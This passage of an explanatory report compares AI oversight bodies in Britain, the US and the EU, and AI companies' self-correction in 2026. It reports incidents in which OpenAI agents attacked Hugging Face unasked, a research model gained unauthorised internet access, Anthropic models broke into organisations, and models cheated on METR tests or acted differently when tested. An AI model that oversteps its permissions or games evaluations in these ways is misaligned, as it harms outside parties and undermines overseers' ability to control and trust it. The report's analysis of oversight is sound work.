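The board's troubles support the idea that a shared fear helps keep a safety institution working. An explosion at one chemical plant rarely threatens business at the others, and most people never choose a chemical company the way they choose an airline. Members of Congress also have a personal stake in air safety because they fly every week. The board is designed almost as well as the NTSB, but fewer powerful people would miss it if it closed.

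The board was still open at the end of November 2026, but its future was unsettled. A stopgap law was funding federal agencies until 11 December, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published the text of its bill for the EPA and related agencies on 12 November, but a week later Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) described the wider budget talks as deadlocked.

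Empty seats may threaten the Chemical Safety Board more than its budget does. Only two of its five members remain, too few for a quorum. The EPA's inspector general, who also oversees the board, warned in May that it was "challenged in meeting its mission" without a full membership, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board’s effectiveness*. In June the board revised its plan for a vacancy in the chair, under which one member takes over the chair's administrative work (Chemical Safety Board, 2026). Both members' terms end in February 2027, and the board will then have no members unless the president nominates successors and the Senate confirms them.

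## What has become of the government AI safety institutes?

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, and both have since taken "safety" out of the name. The British institute has grown and has a good reputation for finding flaws in new models. The American one still has skilled staff, but it lost two directors between April and July 2026, and Congress has given it the same budget three years in a row. Neither has ever had the legal power to keep a dangerous model off the market. The European Union's AI Office has that power, but it also has to encourage people to use AI.

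### How the British institute began

In 2023 the British government gave £100 million to a taskforce on the most advanced AI models and put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when he hosted a summit on AI risk at Bletchley Park. Like the biologists at Asilomar, he and his advisers acted because they were worried about what might happen, not because a disaster had already occurred.

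The institute is part of the government's science department. Parliament has never passed a law about it, so a minister could close it without a vote. It can't demand access to models, but developers have agreed to let it test theirs, often before release. Its staff try, for example, to get a model to help plan a biological attack or break into a computer network, and they look for ways around the safeguards that should make it refuse. By late 2025 the institute had reported finding a way around the safeguards in every system it had tested. It also gives away its testing software so outsiders can run similar tests.

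Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 article, compares the British institute with its American counterpart. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. This is good evidence that the British testers find real problems, but weaker evidence that the American testers don't, since they may have reported theirs privately.

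The British institute's influence depends heavily on personal ties. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. These ties help the institute's findings reach people who can act on them, but could disappear with a change of government.

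### From safety to security in London

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team with the Home Office to study how criminals use AI.

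Much of the work stayed the same. The institute had tested from the start whether models could help people with weapons and hacking, and it continued to study whether people could lose control of AI systems, how well chatbots persuade people, and how users come to depend on them emotionally. The main loss was research on bias. Biased AI can already harm people, for example when an employer uses it to sort job applicants. Britain's data protection and equality regulators can still deal with such cases, but they have less technical expertise than the institute.

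Three days before the announcement, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris, and critics suspected that Kyle chose the new name to please Washington. They may have been right, but he changed the institute's duties openly, and it can still carry out those that remain. By the test set out at the start, this was a change of policy rather than decay.

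### Three names in three years

The Biden administration put the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards and does little regulating. Congress passed no law to create it. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models, and NIST's list of the institute's publications includes joint tests of two models with its British counterpart before their release.

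In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in its title. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

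The centre now has something close to a dual mandate. A presentation by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre. The first was supporting the "diffusion and adoption" of AI throughout the US economy, and another was supporting the secure deployment of American AI. According to its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre must also help protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. This creates a conflict, because publishing a serious danger found in an American model gives foreign governments a better reason to regulate that model.

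This conflict is milder than the one at the Atomic Energy Commission, which both paid for reactor research and licensed reactors. The centre does not fund or license AI companies.

The centre got its third name after the White House issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September 2026. President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name alone did not change what the centre could do. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order changes no statute and that the new term has, for now, the same legal meaning as the old one.

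### A director for four days

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the centre. The White House removed him four days later, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The dismissal was legal because the director, unlike members of the National Transportation Safety Board, has no legal protection against removal. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. Since Fall's resignation, the head of NIST has also been acting director of the centre.

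In May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to submit models for testing. The details later disappeared from its website, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026). The department gave no explanation. The testing may have gone ahead anyway, but the public cannot check what the companies promised.

On 2 June Trump ordered a wider system of voluntary tests. A developer can give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before sharing it with other trusted partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency were to design the system, and only had to consult Commerce through NIST. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that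 the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to qualify and that the order rules out any compulsory licence. The order left the government's main specialists in AI testing with a smaller role than agencies that do many other things, though it makes sense to give the NSA a large role because the tests concern hacking and some are secret.

The centre also had little influence over the year's biggest decision about particular models. The administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, after alarm about how well Mythos could find and exploit software flaws. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The treasury secretary and the chief of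 staff again did much of the pushing when the administration later reopened access.

### What did the centre stop publishing?

In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. In November the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre was no longer publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped.

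That description is too broad. NIST's list includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and an item on its August successor, GLM-5.3. It also includes new work with the British institute. In October the centre, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes. So the halt was either temporary or limited to some of the centre's work.

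If the halt was limited to American models, it would be worse than a general one. Warnings about Chinese models do the administration no harm and may help American companies sell more. A report on a dangerous flaw in an American model would help the public more, because far more Americans use American ones, but it would embarrass companies that the administration wants to succeed.

### Ten million dollars

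Congress gave the centre $10 million in each of the past three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the British institute's budget at almost six times the centre's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times.

Reported figures for the centre's funding differ mostly because of a loan. Transformer counts $15 million, which includes part of the $10 million the centre is borrowing over two years from a federal technology fund. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million from Congress.

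$15 million × almost 6 = a little under $90 million

$10 million × about 8 = about $80 million

Both therefore put the British budget at between $80 million and $90 million a year. The British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. The gap matters because people who can test advanced AI can earn far more at an AI company. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources".

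### The bill to put the centre into law

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored a bill that would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. If both chambers don't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

Obernolte thinks the centre needs about $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee, then withdrew the amendment, saying it was too early to know the right figure. Transformer, citing two unnamed people, reports that a House rule would have blocked anything above $20 million. Even with $20 million, the centre would have less than a quarter of the British institute's budget.

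A law would still be worth having, because it would make the centre harder to close and might help it recruit people who don't want to join an office that could be closed. But it would not by itself make any company submit a model or any official consider the results.

The bill would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some members of Congress have considered another department, such as Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's main job is to help businesses grow. This is the old argument for separating safety from promotion. But moving the centre might only exchange one conflict of interest for another, since each of those departments has interests of its own. The Department of Energy has agreements with AI companies to build supercomputers, and the War Department wants to use AI in weapons and intelligence.

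### Towards the White House

In October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing the news site The Information, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Information attributed the plan to an unnamed White House official. An unnamed Commerce official told the site that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. A month later the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, wrote that the centre's staff had been told to report informally to a White House office.

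The two accounts agree on the direction but not the details, and neither shows a formal change in who runs the centre. The first did come partly from the White House, which had little reason to invent it.

Some people think the change could help by giving the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House official similarly said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to the decisions. The Mythos affair supports this, because the people who decided what to do about the model were in or near the White House, and the centre had little influence on them from inside NIST. In Britain, Leung's second job as the prime minister's adviser seems to have strengthened the institute.

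The British institute still publishes its findings, which makes it harder for a prime minister to ignore a warning. If the American centre reports to the White House in private, the president's staff can weaken or withhold its conclusions, much as the Atomic Energy Commission withheld its worst accident estimate for eight years. Moving three senior people out of a small centre would also leave fewer people to do the tests. Closeness to the White House would be much less worrying if the centre had a legal right to publish its assessments, with secret details removed.

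### An accord and a task force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of protection that each company promised to set up: controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both.

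All of this is voluntary, and three of the four layers are inside the company. The outside auditor is the most promising part, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one, as steamboat owners could with their inspectors under the Act of 1838. California has since passed laws to vet AI auditors, which could help. No one has publicly described a role for the government's own testers under the accord. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what government testing was for if companies set up their own evaluations and hired outsiders to do the rest.

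The government could at least check whether the companies keep their promises. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. After the force's first meeting, Clayton said it had set out "a protocol and path" for making sure the companies carried out the accord, according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), published by the conservative site RedState. More than three weeks later, the Associated Press found that the administration had still not explained how it would monitor the companies.

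The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which gives it until around the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. It has asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological threats and the control of models. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, citing media reports of the Force's charter, adds that the Force will consider whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a law would be more useful than most of the accord, because officials cannot respond to incidents they don't know about.

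But Trump also told the Force to ensure that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and its report must cover the dangers of too much regulation, so it is another body with two tasks. It is also temporary so far, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that it had no lasting strategy backed by Congress.

### Europe's AI Office and its two tasks

The EU AI Office opened in 2024 as part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Unlike the British and American bodies, it enforces a law, the AI Act of 2024. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and make a developer reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide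 annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

The Office also has to promote AI. Some of its units support European developers and help European companies and public services adopt AI, while others enforce the AI Act. They all answer to one director. The Minerals Management Service was organised similarly, with leasing and safety in the same division.

The conflict works differently in Europe because the most powerful models come mainly from American companies, which the Office has no duty to promote. The Office may find it easier to be strict with them than with a European developer such as France's Mistral. But many of the European businesses it encourages to use AI depend on American models. If the Office took one of those models off the market, it would undo some of its own work, and the businesses would complain loudly. Deciding whether to do so will test the Office's independence,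 much as the finished Fermi reactor might have tested the Atomic Energy Commission's.

### Which steps of correction has each body gained or lost?

| Step | British institute | American centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a danger | Gained staff, money and early access to models | Gained new testing agreements, lost two directors | Gained a legal right to documents and tests |
| Decide what to do | Can only advise | Can only advise, and had little say in 2026 | Decides as part of the Commission |
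| Enforce the decision | Never could | Never could | Gained fines and recalls in August 2026 |
| Retain the lesson | Gained public reports and shared testing tools | Issued guidance on incidents, but had to stop publishing some assessments | Gained legal duties that outlast its staff |

The American centre shows the clearest signs of decay. It never had the power to decide or enforce, but it still has the duty to evaluate models, and in 2026 it lost leaders and, at least for a time, the freedom to report what it found. No law or published decision explains those losses. The centre's turn towards innovation in 2025 and its unchanged budget should be judged differently, because the turn was an announced policy and Congress sets the budget in public, though an unchanged budget becomes harder to defend as the work grows.

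The centre is still worth repairing. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead research at OpenAI on making models do what their users intend, and Transformer reports that the centre's staff are widely regarded as some of the best technical talent in Washington.

Detection is also becoming harder for all three bodies, because AI systems increasingly act on their own instead of only answering questions. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is correct may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. The tester needs a record of every step to find it. In Britain and the United States, testers get that record only if the developer chooses to share it.

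## Can AI companies correct themselves as fast as their systems improve?

The companies that develop the most advanced AI models have a dual mandate, because each one builds and sells its models and also decides whether they are safe to release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both weakened their safety promises since 2023, but in 2026 both also stopped work that was worth a great deal of money to them. The length of task that AI models can complete, the usual measure of their progress, doubles about every four months. The companies have responded to some dangers faster than that, within weeks, but they have sometimes taken months to disclose a danger, and new laws take longer still.

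### OpenAI's changing promises

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 so that it could develop AI for everyone's benefit without having to make money. It soon needed more computing power than donors would pay for. In 2019 it created a company, under the nonprofit's control, that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return.

In July 2023 OpenAI started a Superalignment team to work out within four years how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after starting it. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams, where some of the work continued without its own budget and deadline.

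OpenAI had meanwhile published its Preparedness Framework, a policy on testing models for dangerous abilities such as helping people to make biological weapons. Under the first version, from December 2023, the company would not release a model if the risk was still high after safeguards. In April 2025 it added that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without similar safeguards, though it promised to say so publicly.

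In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have opposed the change, insisted that the nonprofit's safety committee keep the power to halt a release. The power is real, but most of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so the committee was fairly close to the people running the business.

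### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had not asked them to attack the site.

On 18 August OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was slowing down because of the attack and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the framework's highest level of hacking ability. For two weeks it paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety.

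OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but later that month it again stopped training its most capable models, after a research model gained internet access it was not supposed to have. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

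The shelved release is the most impressive of these decisions, because OpenAI had already paid to build the model. The two training pauses together lasted less than four weeks. OpenAI also had to think about lawsuits and regulators after its agents attacked another business, so we can't tell how much of this it would have done for safety alone.

### Anthropic's changing promises

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees own no shares in the company and would gradually gain the right to choose most of its directors. The trustees can therefore change who runs Anthropic, but they do not approve each model.

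In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This change is sensible in that if one careful company stops while others continue, less careful ones may take the lead. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company may seldom have a lead large enough to trigger the promise. OpenAI's 2025 exception has a similar weakness. Both companies' promises now depend partly on what their rivals do, and they become weaker as competition increases.

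The new policy relies more on published goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do this. Anthropic says it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This is an encouraging sign that correction can speed up, but Anthropic itself chose the goal, compared the results and declared success.

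Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which the company adopts good practices and competition for staff and customers makes others copy them. He is unusually frank about his own dual mandate, admitting that the strategy works better if Anthropic is ahead and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

### What Anthropic stopped in 2026

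Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. In August the company said it had halted hacking tests that reached outside its own systems and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

On 30 November Amodei announced a larger delay, with Anthropic putting off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes his warning that the delay could grow if Anthropic was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, those that advance the state of the art. That pause has no end date and will last until the company is better at detecting misuse.

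Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay of Anthropic's next AI model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It was also building tightly restricted computer clusters to protect its models from theft, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

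The delay came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the company's value at $2 trillion on its first day and around $1.3 trillion since. Amodei called the delays costly, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares jumped on the news. Investors may have thought that safety would help the business, or that six weeks would make little difference, but one day's share price is weak evidence for either.

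### Do the pauses make up for the weaker promises?

The pauses are better evidence than any policy document of what these companies will do when safety requires them to give something up. In February, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, yet in November it delayed a model even though no accident had forced it to. Google was moving quickly while Anthropic waited. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

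Outsiders can't check how much Anthropic gave up by delaying, because large technical projects often run late and nobody outside the company knows whether it would have been ready to start in November. Reassigning more than 100 technical staff is stronger evidence that it gave something up.

Even a costly pause is no substitute for a binding promise, which matters most when managers would rather not keep it. NASA's bar on shuttle launches did not save *Challenger*, because a manager could waive it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's managers have shown that they can pause, but they can end a pause whenever they decide they have done enough, and they have not yet shown that anyone else could make them stop.

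### How fast are the systems improving?

The best-known measure comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models try the same tasks. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. A horizon of two hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can work for two hours.

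METR's table of January 2026 lists a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. The horizon grew about 61-fold, or 5.9 doublings, in 29 months.

29 months ÷ 5.9 doublings ≈ 4.9 months per doubling

Other estimates differ, mainly because they cover different periods. The UK's AI Security Institute calculated its estimate from METR's 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The last row comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which describes METR's chart before an update in November.

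| Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| METR, January 2026, all models since 2019 | About 6.5 months |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | About 3 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, May 2026, METR's 80% horizon | 4.2 months |
| METR's chart before the November 2026 update | About 4 months |

Four months is a reasonable middle figure for the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could make them 2.3 times too high or too low.

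### Why the latest readings are unreliable

METR's tests have become too easy for the best models. In May 2026 it warned that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had just scored at least 16 hours.

The horizons are also hard to measure because models can cheat, by exploiting a fault in the test or breaking the rules of the task to get a better score. In June, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts. Rost (2026) writes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can also tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. If so, even complete access to a model may not show how it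 behaves in ordinary use.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research were getting harder to measure. By then, METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks. One required models to design new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. They are therefore improving fastest at work that a computer can mark, which is mostly what METR's original chart measured.

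Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than the charts suggest. By his reading, the length of task that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time in the company's own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters expected. His argument is a strong reason not to treat a horizon as a measure of what AI can do in an ordinary job. It is less reassuring about hacking, where an agent can often check for itself whether an attack has worked.

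### Is AI speeding up its own development?

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed, with great uncertainty, around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

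METR cautioned that Anthropic's index of test scores covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that AI let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence. It added that one person may write code much faster without the whole company progressing at the same rate.

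The public also can't see most of the evidence. Anthropic gave METR's researchers unusually deep access, including about 15 interviews and test scores for unreleased models. But it could remove anything from the published report, and it removed most of what METR found informative, saying that competitors could have used it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that the report "is missing too much".

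The secrecy matters because Anthropic's policy treats a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research as a threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not speaking for it, as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed that threshold already. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to say exactly how much. In practice, Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold and controls most of the evidence anyone would need to dispute its decision.

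Outside evaluators usually work on similar terms. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has since promised six METR employees much the same access as its own staff, but Mother Jones points out that the arrangement still depends on company policy.

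### How long did the companies take to correct themselves?

The next table gives the main dates for three incidents. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates of the Hugging Face attack.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public knew | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face | Announced a training pause on 18 August and restarted its largest run on 28 August |
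| Anthropic models break into three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Described pauses in testing and training on 31 August |
| OpenAI research model gains internet access | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | Resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred |

Press Trust of India dates OpenAI's last incident to 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, which may be a typo for 20.

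Detection was the weakest step. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic's models first broke into another organisation at least three months before the company told the public. Anthropic made its announcement two weeks after Hugging Face's, which may have prompted Anthropic to look harder.

The companies acted faster once they knew what had happened, but a restart does not prove they had solved the problem. OpenAI restarted its largest run in August, and another model got past its controls in September. Before resuming in October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the new flaws they found. On 22 October, METR and another group, Redwood Research, published further weaknesses they had found in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting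 its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### When do the laws take effect?

Correction from outside the companies mostly has to wait for lawmakers. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares their slowness to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

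California moved relatively quickly. Since January 2026, its law SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish their safety measures and report serious incidents within 72 hours. That deadline could have made a difference in 2026, although the 72 hours start only when a company knows about an incident.

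The European Union, by contrast, has delayed its rules for "high-risk" AI, which covers systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring. The rules were due to begin in August 2026, but a law passed that summer moved the first of them to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready. The EU's separate duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already apply.

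### How many doublings?

The next table applies the reactor calculation to AI, dividing each lag by a doubling time of four months, or about 122 days.

| Lag | Length | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September incident to the restart of training | 11 days | 0.1 |
| Hugging Face attack to the restart of OpenAI's largest run | 48 days | 0.4 |
| Hugging Face attack to the restart on 1 October | 82 days | 0.7 |
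| Anthropic's first breach to its disclosure | 3 to 4 months | 0.75 to 1 |
| New York's Act, from signature to taking effect | 12 months | 3 |
| EU AI Act, from taking effect to its first high-risk duties | 40 months | 10 |

The same calculation gave 3.2 for the reactors' emergency cooling, counting up to the first nuclear test. By this measure, the companies' own corrections have been much quicker than that, while New York's law has been about as slow. Ten doublings would make tasks about a thousand times longer, so the EU's rules will apply to systems very different from those lawmakers had in mind.

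These figures may make the companies look faster than they were, because the lag should be counted until a remedy works, and we don't yet know whether October's repairs do. The rows for the laws start when each law passed or took effect, though people had worried about the dangers for years before that. METR's finding about Anthropic concerns test scores, not task length. If task length also began to grow twice as fast, every figure in the last column would double.

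### Why task length is not a measure of danger

A model with a longer time horizon is more capable, but its danger also depends on what it tries to do, what it can access and how good its safeguards are. A task that might take a person a minute, such as deleting a hospital's records, can do far more harm than one that takes months, such as translating a novel.

A time horizon measures how well a model does on its own, so it doesn't account for the number of copies, which also matters. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some doublings may also matter far more than others. Going from 10 minutes to 20 might change very little, while a later doubling might let a model finish an attack that no earlier model could.

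Better AI can also help people correct dangers. OpenAI's agents found flaws in its defences, and Amodei says the thousands of problems Anthropic fixed are typical of what AI is now uncovering across the industry. But people still have to put the repairs to use. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in their source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was dangerous. They released no new version at the time, so everyone using the old version stayed exposed for months.

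### Proposals to pace development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued that AI companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He wanted external evaluators inside every leading company, common limits for companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thought researchers could now make good use of the extra time, because current models are useful to study.

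In November, he turned this into five principles for a law. Leading companies would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and regulators could block its training or use. Outside evaluators would get access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors do.

Amodei's most specific proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. The wait would not apply to safety work, and a qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic has already imposed a 14-day wait on itself. Amodei's last principle would stop companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of ability unless their safety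 had improved to match. An agency such as the American government's testing centre would set those levels.

Judging by 2026, 60 to 90 days seems a sensible range. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI needed 48 days to restart its largest run and 82 days to reach the safeguards it had in October. Fourteen days looks short, because OpenAI took a week just to discover that its own agents were responsible.

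### Objections to the proposals

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei thinks hard about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also fears that rules for leading developers would protect them, because they can afford large teams of lawyers. Stigler would have expected an industry to ask for rules that protect it. Amodei would apply the rules only to the leading companies, which spares small firms but could make it harder for one of them to catch up. The officials may instead prove too weak, as the American testing centre's troubles suggest.

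thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but doubts that it is strong enough. A company that wanted to could fill in a risk assessment without taking it seriously, and tests achieve little if nothing happens when a model fails. He also thinks that the companies have not given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implied, because they want to protect their trade secrets. These are good objections to voluntary measures. The power to block a model would answer part of them, if regulators were prepared to use it.

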